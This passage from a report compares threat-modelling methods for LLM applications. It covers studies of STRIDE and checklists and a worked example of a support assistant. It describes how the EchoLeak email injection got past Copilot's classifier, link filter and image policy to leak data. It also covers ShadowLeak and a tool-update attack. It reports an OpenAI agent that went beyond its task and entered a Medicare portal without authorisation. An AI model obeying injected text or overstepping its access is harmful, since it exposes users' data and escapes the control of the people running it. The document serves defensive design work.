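| Correct threats | 14.3 and 11.6 | 5.3 and 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 and 15 | 11.3 and 9.5 |
| Hours spent | 3.5 and 3.95 | 2.3 and 1.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 and 3.27 | 2.5 and 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 and 0.58 | 0.40 and 0.43 |

STRIDE per element did slightly better in the original study and slightly worse in the replication, but neither difference in productivity or precision was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two variants were equivalent and could not show that they were. The totals were probably lower in the replication because the students worked in pairs instead of groups of three to five and had about half as much time.

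Results varied far more between teams than between variants. In the replication, precision ranged from 0 to 0.87, and the number of correct threats from 0 to 10. One pair produced 63 of the 135 incorrect threats in its group. Some of this variation reflects the marking, because the researchers counted an entry as incorrect if it lacked a description or an assumption, even if the threat might have been real.

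With so much variation, small experiments can reveal little. Given the spread in the replication, a study would need about 48 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two correct threats per team at the usual significance level. The replication had 12 teams in one group and 10 in the other. A team choosing between the two variants can reasonably pick whichever it finds easier. The students who used STRIDE per interaction tended to like it more.

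Students found plenty of spoofing, information disclosure and denial of service threats, but few of repudiation or elevation of privilege, about two per team. The neglected categories matter more for the support assistant, because looking for repudiation threats exposes its missing log and looking for elevation of privilege leads to the cause of its lookup flaw. Tuma and Mbaka note that experts spread their attention more evenly, while novices report many threats of tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. In theory, STRIDE's chart of threats for each type of element makes an analyst consider every category, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to recognise a repudiation threat.

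Tuma and Mbaka also cite a study by Van Landuyt and Joosen of the assumptions students write down during a STRIDE analysis. The students used most of these assumptions to justify or dismiss a threat. An assumption such as "Past cases are our own records" would lead a team to dismiss the support assistant's most unusual flaw. Checking the written assumptions first may therefore reveal more flaws than rereading the list of threats.

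### Two teams of engineers

Fewer experiments have involved professionals. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, 2019) observed two teams of automotive experts analysing software that updates a vehicle's control units through a mobile app. The team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and the team of four used eSTRIDE, a variant that first marks the most valuable assets on the diagram and then looks only for threats to those. After three hours of training, each team had up to six hours for the analysis.

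| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too little information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The STRIDE team documented twice as many threats, but more than half were too vague to assess. One entry reads, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat but specified a way of collecting the data. The study reports perfect precision for both teams because its formula leaves out the vague entries. If the vague entries counted as incorrect, the STRIDE team's precision would be 12 out of 27, or 44%, which is close to the students' result.

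The vague entries were mostly low-priority threats, and the eSTRIDE team had discussed about half of them and judged them infeasible. More importantly, the eSTRIDE team found all four of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, and four others.

The study is too small to show that a team should start from its assets, as an attack tree also does by starting from a goal. It had one team per method, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that some of the differences came from how the people worked together. eSTRIDE was also no faster at reaching the important threats, because its team spent the first day preparing the diagram. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early and could have spent that time describing its vague entries.

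Both teams, at their most focused, needed about five minutes to work through a single threat thoroughly. At that rate, the 166 checks on the small firm's email system would take nearly 14 hours. This is an upper estimate, because real teams dismiss many checks in seconds.

### Attack trees and data-flow diagrams

There is less evidence on attack trees, and it comes from comparisons with misuse cases, which describe step by step how an attacker would use a system. According to Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Opdahl and Sindre found in an experiment that students identified more threats with attack trees. Karpati and colleagues later made the same comparison with practitioners and saw the same tendency, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a third comparison, Diallo and colleagues found that misuse cases were easy to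 learn but produced output that was hard to read.

These results give some support to attack trees as a way to generate threats, but they don't compare attack trees with STRIDE, a canvas or a checklist. They are also counts of threats, which are weak evidence of how well a tree shows several modest flaws combining, the quality that makes it useful.

Early results in this field often fail to replicate. Labunets and colleagues first found that a visual risk assessment method identified more threats than a textual one, but when they repeated the experiment, the two methods were statistically equivalent.

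The 2024 paper by Mbaka and Tuma also reports a pilot study of a basic assumption of STRIDE, that a data-flow diagram helps people think about threats. They gave 41 master's students 20 threats to two common systems, ten real and ten bogus, and asked which were real. Some students also had a diagram, some could consult ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some had both and some had neither.

| Material | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Right answers, of 20 |
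|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with ChatGPT accepted more threats, both real and bogus, and all of them took its first answer. Those with both aids got 10.7 out of 20 right, barely more than the 10 expected from guessing.

The diagram gave no visible benefit and may have made things worse. Students without it accepted more real threats, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Mbaka and Tuma report no major difference on this measure and no significant effect on the others. Each group had only about ten students, so the evidence of harm is weak.

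This isn't a reason to stop drawing diagrams, because the students judged threats that someone else had found, on systems that many of them already knew, and they hadn't drawn the diagram. For the support assistant, most of the benefit came from drawing the diagram, when the team had to ask who writes to the case store. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a fuller study by Mbaka and colleagues in 2025 also found that written descriptions are sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether an analysis is complete. Reviewers of a finished threat model should therefore get a written description of the system as well as the diagram.

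### Checklists against other ways of reading

The best-known experiments on checklists come from other kinds of inspection. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students in teams of three searched two requirements documents for faults. Some read without a set method, some used a checklist, and others followed scenarios. Each scenario was a procedure for finding one class of fault, and each reader had a different class.

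Readers who used scenarios found more faults, doing better on the faults their scenario targeted and no worse on the rest. Readers who used a checklist did no better than those without a method.

In a 2022 code review experiment, *Less Is More* by Braz and colleagues, 150 participants reviewed a code change that contained a vulnerability. Most had several years of professional experience. Telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist matched the vulnerability.

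Neither result applies directly to LLM application design. The 1995 checklist was general, and its readers looked for faults in requirements, such as missing functions. A checklist item that names the draft page and prescribes a test with two images is more like a scenario than like that checklist. STRIDE also resembles the scenarios, because it gives people a procedure and separate classes of threat, but the students who used it still neglected two classes.

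The code review result suggests that much of a checklist's benefit may come from focusing reviewers on security, and a team that has called a security review is already focused on it. But a list can also supply knowledge, which reviewers need more when the threats are unfamiliar. Many developers can recognise common coding flaws, whereas the small firm's developers said they would have missed some of the AI threats altogether. A canvas or ranked list might therefore help an LLM team more than the checklist helped code reviewers, but that is a guess.

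### The comparison that nobody has published

No published trial seems to have given some teams a canvas or checklist and others a formal threat model, and compared what they found in the same LLM product. The nearest study, by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, covers three methods, but all are forms of threat modelling, and the researchers, rather than the firm's developers, applied them.

Such a trial could use VulnBank, which has an AI customer-support feature and a public list of flaws. The organisers could rename it, as Adamov and colleagues did, and exclude anyone who recognises it. They would need to add a few flaws that appear on neither the OWASP list nor the canvas, so that teams aren't scored only on flaws those documents already cover. They would also need to record the hours each team spends, because a canvas that finds half as many flaws in a tenth of the time could still be the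 better choice for a small firm. The greatest obstacle is probably the number of people needed. If results varied as much as they did among Mbaka and Tuma's students, the trial would need two groups of 48 pairs, or 192 participants, and professionals are harder to recruit than students.

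## What each method finds and how to use them together

Without such a trial, the support assistant is the closest available thing to a side-by-side comparison, because the same design went through all five methods. In the table, "prompted directly" means that a team following the method honestly would come across the flaw. "Prompted if the reviewer looks further" means that the subject comes up, but the team could satisfy the wording and keep the flaw, or would need a fact that the method doesn't supply. The canvas is version 2.3, the checklist is OWASP's from 2024, and the risk list is OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, with its entries read in full. The attack tree's goal is to read another customer's record.

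| Flaw | Canvas | Risk list | Checklist | STRIDE | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft page loads images from any address | Prompted directly | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted if the reviewer looks further |
| Lookup tool reads every customer's record | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted directly | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted directly | Prompted directly |
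| Closed cases return to the store unchecked | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted directly | Not prompted | Prompted directly | Prompted if the reviewer looks further |
| No log links an action to the text behind it | Not prompted | Not prompted | Prompted if the reviewer looks further | Prompted directly | Not prompted |
| Policy replies go out unreviewed | Prompted directly | Prompted directly | Prompted directly | Not prompted | Prompted if the reviewer looks further |

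The five flaws were hand-picked for this example, so the table illustrates how the methods differ but doesn't measure how often any of them finds a real flaw. If a tampered model file replaced the image leak, the canvas would have one direct hit instead of two, and the ranked list would have one more, under Supply Chain.

Some of the marks are judgement calls, such as the canvas's mark for the lookup tool and the attack tree's mark for the policy replies. The marks in the checklist column depend heavily on which checklist a team uses. In the slides for their talk *Builders & Breakers Part II*, the security engineers Rasokat and Komenda (2026) summarise one chapter of OWASP's newer verification standard, the AISVS, as treating retrieved text and tool output as untrusted. A team using that standard would encounter the case-store flaw directly.

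The canvas and STRIDE are the only pair that leads reviewers directly to all five flaws. Reviewers need extra knowledge to find the image leak with any method except the canvas, and only STRIDE leads them directly to the missing log. Pairing the ranked list with either the canvas or STRIDE leads them directly to four.

### EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant leak data

Real flaws are a harder test, because nobody designed them to suit a method. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material. An outsider sends an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When an employee later asks Copilot a question,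 it may retrieve that email along with internal documents, and its answer then leaks confidential text through an image address, as the support assistant's draft page could.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public on June 11, and reported no known use against customers. The flaw's severity is uncertain. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, although both described an attack that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

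Copilot had several of the controls listed on the canvas: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a Content Security Policy that limited where images could come from. The attack got past all of them. The email read like a note to a human colleague, the filter missed a less common way of writing links, and the policy allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

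A canvas review before release would therefore have gone well, since the team could have ticked the input filter, the link filter and the allow-list. The two-image test proposed earlier for the support assistant's draft page would also have passed, because a direct request to an outside server did fail. The test needs a third image at an approved address that can forward requests, and the tester would have to know which approved services do that.

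A ranked list would have named the steps of the attack for the team. Reddy and Gujral match it to five categories of OWASP's 2023 edition, including prompt injection, excessive agency and insecure output handling. But Microsoft already knew about prompt injection, because it had built a classifier against it. The problem was that several partial defences failed one after another, which a list of separate categories doesn't show.

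STRIDE does better on the central fault, because its elevation of privilege check at the model covers an outsider with no access of their own who gains the use of an employee's. The forwarding service is harder to catch. Microsoft owned it, so an analyst who skips flows between trusted parts would have missed it.

The attack tree fits this attack best in hindsight. Three steps must all succeed: hostile text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the data gets out. A team therefore needs to block only one of them reliably. Reddy and Gujral describe a way to block the first step, in which Copilot would never use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The attack then "fails by design", even if the filters miss it, but Copilot would ignore some useful emails.

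A related flaw shows why a team should list every way data can leave the system. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, an email made ChatGPT's research agent look for sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address that contained their contents. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so controls in the user's browser could not catch it, and monitoring at the user's company might not have recorded it. A review limited to what appears on the screen would have missed this risk, but a diagram that showed the agent's web access as a way for data to leave would have revealed it.

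All of this is easier to say in hindsight. Reddy and Gujral wrote roughly two months after the disclosure, did not reproduce the attack, and don't describe what design reviews Microsoft had done. The small firm's email system already needs 166 checks, so a STRIDE analysis of Copilot would probably have hundreds of entries, and the forwarding service might have been one line with a low rating. A team can dismiss a flaw that a method finds, and no reconstruction can show whether that would have happened here.

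### An agent that overstepped with no attacker

The other case needs no hostile email. In *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Jose reports for Reuters that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while researching public medical spending. The Australian government disclosed this in September 2026. OpenAI says that the incident was unintentional, that it learned of it only in August, and that it found no evidence the agent had accessed patient records. Jose mentions no outsider who planted instructions, and the agent went too far while doing a legitimate task.

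Much of the canvas is useless here. An input filter would not flag a request to research medical spending, and there is no offender to suspend under Rule 4. Least privilege, sandboxing and human approval still apply, because they limit what a model can do regardless of its reasons.

OWASP's ranked lists fit the case better, because Excessive Agency and the agentic list's Rogue Agents both apply with or without an attacker. The 2024 checklist has no items about agents. According to Rasokat and Komenda's summary, the relevant AISVS chapter includes budgets, human approval and a policy check before each action.

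STRIDE's checks for external entities don't cover harm that the system does to them. On a diagram drawn by the agent's developer, the Medicare portal is an external entity, so the team checks only whether it could be impersonated or could deny an action. The portal's owners would call the event elevation of privilege, but they weren't at the design review. A team can close the gap by adding a question for each external entity: "What could our system do to them?" For the support assistant, this would bring up the possibility that a fault in the send function emails one customer the same reply 500 times.

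An attack tree needs an attacker's goal, and this case has none. Fault trees, the older diagrams for analysing accidents, still work. The root would be "our agent enters a system that it has no permission to use", with two branches that must both occur: the agent tries a way past an access control, and nothing between the agent and the network refuses the request. Attack costs don't apply to these branches, because nobody is weighing up the effort. The team can only ask which branch it can reliably prevent. That is probably the second, since a developer can restrict which addresses and operations a tool allows but can't guarantee what the model will try.

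OpenAI's late discovery is also a design issue. Earlier detection would not have prevented the first entry, but it could have shortened whatever followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. Australia now plans to make AI companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that reporting has so far been at their discretion. A review of any agent that can reach other people's systems should therefore name the person who would tell the owners of those systems if something went wrong.

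### Which documents assume an attacker

In practice, the short documents tend to cover accidents as well as attacks, while the formal methods focus on attacks. An attack tree assumes an attacker by definition. STRIDE's six properties could fail by accident, but its threat names describe hostile acts, and its standard chart comes from vulnerability records.

The short documents cover more of a mix of attacks and failures that have no attacker. WithSecure's canvas includes checks for invented facts, although its subtitle mentions only jailbreaks and prompt injection. OWASP's ranked list includes Misinformation, and its 2024 checklist covers contracts, training and regulation, where most failures have no attacker. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" isn't limited to any particular cause, so it is the easiest place for a team to bring up mistakes.

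Some practitioners deliberately leave wrong answers out of scope. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk by members of NVIDIA's AI red team, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise teams to accept the risk of misinformation, add citations, educate users, and concentrate on tools, where they think most of the remaining risk lies. This advice suits an assistant for employees who can open the cited document, but it suits the support assistant poorly, because a customer who asks about a refund deadline is relying on the company to know the answer.

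### Is it worth using several methods?

The argument for combining the methods is that they miss different problems, the quicker ones can be run often, and the slower ones find problems specific to the system. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The table can't show that the methods fail in different places, because the flaws were picked to bring out differences. The VulnBank results are better evidence, because Microsoft's tool did well on session flaws but found no flaws in the AI customer support. But the three threat modelling methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied all missed the same five OWASP categories. A team therefore gains little by adding a method that draws on the same sources as the one it already uses.

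An incident at Meta shows why a review should include at least one method that isn't specific to AI. In June 2026, according to Rasokat and Komenda, attackers exploited an AI support workflow that reset passwords without sufficiently checking who was asking, affecting more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. A team with only a list of AI risks might have looked for prompt injection first. A team using STRIDE would ask whether an attacker could impersonate the customer, which leads to the identity check. Lynch and Harang argue more generally that most "AI" vulnerabilities can do damage only when combined with ordinary ones.

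A canvas review is shorter than a STRIDE analysis, but frequent reviews can take more time over a year. Suppose a team does a one-hour canvas review every month and spends eight hours once a year working through the support assistant's 91 STRIDE checks. The canvas then takes twelve hours a year and STRIDE takes eight. The monthly reviews can catch flaws sooner, because a flaw that enters the design at a random time waits an average of about two weeks for a monthly review and six months for an annual one. This helps only with flaws that the canvas can bring up. An unchecked case store would probably still wait for the annual review. There is also no measurement of how often teams with a canvas return to it, although the small firm's developers did ask for short sessions and templates.

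The third premise is right about the support assistant but wrong about which part of the method takes the most time. Drawing the system, which exposed the unchecked case store, takes about an hour, and the 91 checks take most of the time. The pilot study with 41 students also showed only weak evidence that a finished diagram helps people judge threats. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for drawing the system every time than for running every check every time.

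Together, the premises justify combining a drawing of the system, a short list of attacks that reviewers may not know, and a formal analysis of the few parts where private data, outsiders' text and real actions meet. They don't justify running all five methods on everything. Capitella, who designed the canvas, seems to work in a similar way. Practical AI introduces him as someone who applies threat models to AI applications in his daily work.

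### Objections to combining them

Using all five methods duplicates some effort. They all cover the lookup tool, and prompt injection alone appears under several STRIDE letters and several OWASP categories. To limit the repetition, a team should keep one list of findings, organised by the part of the system that needs to change. For example, "Lookup tool: the application, not the model, should choose the customer number" is one finding, even if it came up in several documents. The team should also skip later methods for any part it has already decided to remove.

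False assurance is a more serious problem, because a thick file looks like a careful review. Reddy and Gujral's paper contains an accidental example, a table that uses ticks and crosses to rate eight defences against six steps of the EchoLeak attack. They call the table theoretical in its caption, but write in the text that ticks show "full coverage in our tests", and elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also give the defence of using only internal sources by default a cross at the step where data leaves without a click, although they write that keeping outside mail out of the answers would defeat the attack. A manager who saw only the table would have no reason to doubt its ticks and crosses.

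The same thing happens inside companies whenever a team ticks off a control that is only planned. The team can prevent this by recording whether somebody has designed, built or tested each control, and by leaving the space blank if nobody has.

The objection that lists narrow what reviewers think of is harder to answer. Templates make this narrowing worse by removing the need to think of threats. SecureFlag's *ThreatCanvas Adds Risk Templates for OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* advertises templates (sets of ready-made threats with matching controls) for a threat modelling tool, so that teams can build models "without having to identify specific threats themselves". SecureFlag says this gives teams a consistent baseline and leaves time to judge impact, which is a real benefit for a team that has never heard of memory poisoning. But the support assistant's case store is dangerous because of how this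 company closes its cases, and no template describes that process.

None of the experiments described earlier varied whether people saw a list before or after thinking for themselves, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the precaution has no downside, because if the team writes down its own worries before anyone opens a list, the list can only add to them.

### An order of work

The following order suits a team the size of the support desk's. The roles matter more than the job titles, and one person can hold several, but whoever checks a control should not be the person who built it.

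| Step | Who | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the system, with the writers and readers of every store | The developer who knows it best and someone who uses it daily | A dated diagram |
| 2. Ask what can go wrong, with no list open | The same people and one engineer from another team | A list of worries, including mistakes and harm to outsiders |
| 3. Go through the canvas and the ranked lists | The developer | Controls that are missing, and risks matched to named parts of the diagram |
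| 4. Decide whether the design needs a threat model | The outside engineer | A decision with its reason |
| 5. Apply STRIDE where outsiders' text, private data or tools are involved | The developer and the outside engineer | Threats, each with a decision to fix, remove, pass on or accept |
| 6. Draw an attack tree for the worst one or two harms, or a fault tree for accidents | The same pair | An order for the fixes |
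| 7. Turn the fixes into test items | A tester, or a developer from another part of the product | Results, with the software version and date |
| 8. Accept or reject the remaining risks | The product's owner | A signed list |

Step 1 needs someone who uses the product because developers often know only how the system is supposed to work. Support staff can explain that closing a case saves the customer's whole exchange, and might add that colleagues sometimes paste passwords into cases.

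The drawing comes before the lists for the reason just given. STRIDE comes after them because it supplies categories but no examples. A team that has already read the canvas, for instance, will recognise the image leak when it checks the web page.

The product's owner signs last because some decisions aren't technical. Having staff approve policy replies takes time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refund deadline costs the company and its customers. An engineer can estimate how often the model gets the deadline wrong but shouldn't decide for the company whether that error rate is acceptable.

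### What should trigger another review

A design review describes the system at one point in time. Reddy and Gujral advise treating every new data source or feature as new attack surface and testing it before and after release. People would soon avoid the review if they had to repeat all eight steps each time, so how much they repeat should depend on the change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
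| A new tool, or wider permissions for an old one | The diagram, then STRIDE and the attack tree for that tool |
| A new data source, or new people who can write to an old one | The diagram, then STRIDE for everything that reads from it |
| A new place where output appears, such as a mobile app | The canvas's output controls and the image test |
| A new version of the model from the same supplier | The tests from step 7 |
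| A new model supplier | The diagram, questions about what the supplier stores, and the tests |
| An action that no longer needs approval | Step 2 for that action, and the attack tree |
| An update to a tool that another company runs | A comparison of its description and permissions with the version reviewed |
| An incident, or a blocked attack that got further than expected | Everything along the route it took |
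| A new edition of a ranked list | The new or widened entries only |

A model upgrade usually needs less review than people expect. If the application limits what any output can do, the diagram stays the same, and the tests show whether behaviour has changed. The tests need several runs because a model may respond differently to the same input. An upgrade can matter more if the team widens a tool's permissions because the new model makes the tool more useful, but the first row of the table covers that change.

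Updates to outside tools are easy to overlook. Rasokat and Komenda describe an attack in which someone publishes a legitimate tool for agents and later changes its definition without notice. The agent trusts the update automatically, and nobody reviews the tool again. A team can fix the version of each outside tool and treat each new version as a new tool.

Review triggers fail mostly because the person making a change doesn't recognise that it calls for a review. For example, a developer who adds product manuals to the support assistant's search may think of this as improving its answers and not notice that it adds a data source. Two yes-or-no questions on every change request would catch most of these cases: does the change let anyone new put text in front of the model, and does it let the model's output reach anywhere new? SecureFlag's tool can generate a threat model from a ticket in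 a team's task tracker, which puts the review in the same place as the change. The team should also repeat the whole review once a year, since small changes add up and people leave.

### When a canvas alone is enough

A canvas alone is defensible when the damage from a fully misled model would be small and affect only the person who misled it. Lynch and Harang give a quick way to check. In most serious attacks, they say, untrusted input enters a system, passes through a model or another component that an attacker can manipulate, and produces a result that goes to a tool. If an application takes no untrusted input or has no tools, the full attack can't happen.

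An internal tool might shorten an employee's own paragraph, show the result to the same employee as plain text, and save nothing. At worst, a misled model could produce a bad paragraph. A developer could go through the canvas in 20 minutes, note that images and links don't load, set a length limit and stop there. A STRIDE analysis would add little beyond more documentation.

The conditions need careful checking because, as Lynch and Harang warn, an application probably has more tools than its developers think. A web page that loads images acts as a tool, as the draft page showed, and so does a search index that saves the output for later. The paragraph shortener would no longer qualify if employees started pasting in customers' emails and the page began to display formatted text.

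A threat model is needed if any of the following is true:

- text from one person can influence what the application does for another;
- the model's input contains data that the writer of some other part of that input may not see;
- the output can change a record, send a message, spend money or reach someone else's system without a person deciding each time;
- people outside the company would rely on an answer that nobody checks.

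The support assistant meets all four conditions. The last one doesn't involve an attacker, so a team can address it with a shorter analysis that covers only wrong answers.

Lynch and Harang also sort applications by autonomy, which indicates how hard an application will be to threat model. At Level 1 the calls run in a fixed chain, so the team knows the entire data flow in advance. At Level 2 the flow branches, and the team can trace every path but doesn't know in advance which one a request will take. At Level 3 the calls can loop, and the number of paths grows exponentially. As designed, the support assistant is at Level 3, because the model may call the lookup tool again after reading the result. If the application opened the sender's record before calling the model, the model wouldn't need the tool. That would remove a flaw and bring the flow close to a fixed chain, which would shorten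 every later review.

However, the levels describe calls within one run, and the case store carries text from one run to another. A Level 1 assistant with the same store would still need a threat model. Lynch and Harang's rule is that tainted text remains untrusted, so closing a case doesn't make its text trusted.

### A published practice for comparison

Rasokat and Komenda's slides from an OWASP conference in Vienna contain one of the fuller published routines for using these methods together. Rasokat and Komenda start from an ordinary secure development process and put the threat model, the security design review and an assessment of controls in the design phase, followed by testing and runtime monitoring. For LLM applications, they add tasks to these phases instead of creating a separate process. The threat model also covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage, and the test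 phase includes simulated attacks and repeated tests of prompts.

They also connect threat modelling to a checklist by linking each question in their threat model to a part of the AISVS that a reviewer can mark as pass or fail. Step 7 in the order above is based on this approach.

| Question in the threat model | Part of the AISVS | Equivalent in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke which tool, and with what scope? | C10 | Whose records may the lookup tool open for this email? |
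| Where does untrusted code run? | C9.3 | Little to ask, because the assistant runs no generated code |
| What does the team detect, block and log as it happens? | C12 | Can staff trace a reply to the text behind it? |

The questions cover two of the five flaws, but not the image leak, who writes to the case store, or wrong answers. Other parts of the talk do deal with poisoned memory and checks for false output. A team using these questions would still need the drawing.

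The talk recommends verifying an agent against both the AISVS and OWASP's older standard for web applications, at the same level, because an agent is still an application. Its example is an injected instruction that leads to a privileged tool call. The web standard requires the receiving system to authorise every request, and the AISVS requires the request to carry both the agent's identity and the user's delegated authority. For the support assistant, that user has to be the customer who wrote the email, as in OWASP's remedy for excessive agency.

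Rasokat and Komenda divide the work among three groups. Builders remove unnecessary permissions, add approval steps and introduce logging. Security teams update threat models, keep an inventory of AI tools and test for misuse. Leaders pay for monitoring and require security reviews of AI workflows. The eight steps above leave out that review requirement and start after somebody has agreed to hold a review. A small firm may have no security team, and the outside engineer in the table is a less expert substitute.

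The bigger difference is in testing. Rasokat and Komenda want simulated attacks to run continuously, and they regard periodic ones as a habit from 2025. Under the eight steps, a team tests each fix once and again after a change, which takes less work but would miss a new kind of attack on an unchanged system. Rasokat and Komenda give no results from teams that have followed their routine, so neither its benefit nor the extra work has been measured. A support desk that doesn't have the resources for continuous attacks could still rerun its step 7 tests every night, once someone has automated them, and have a person try new attacks every few months.
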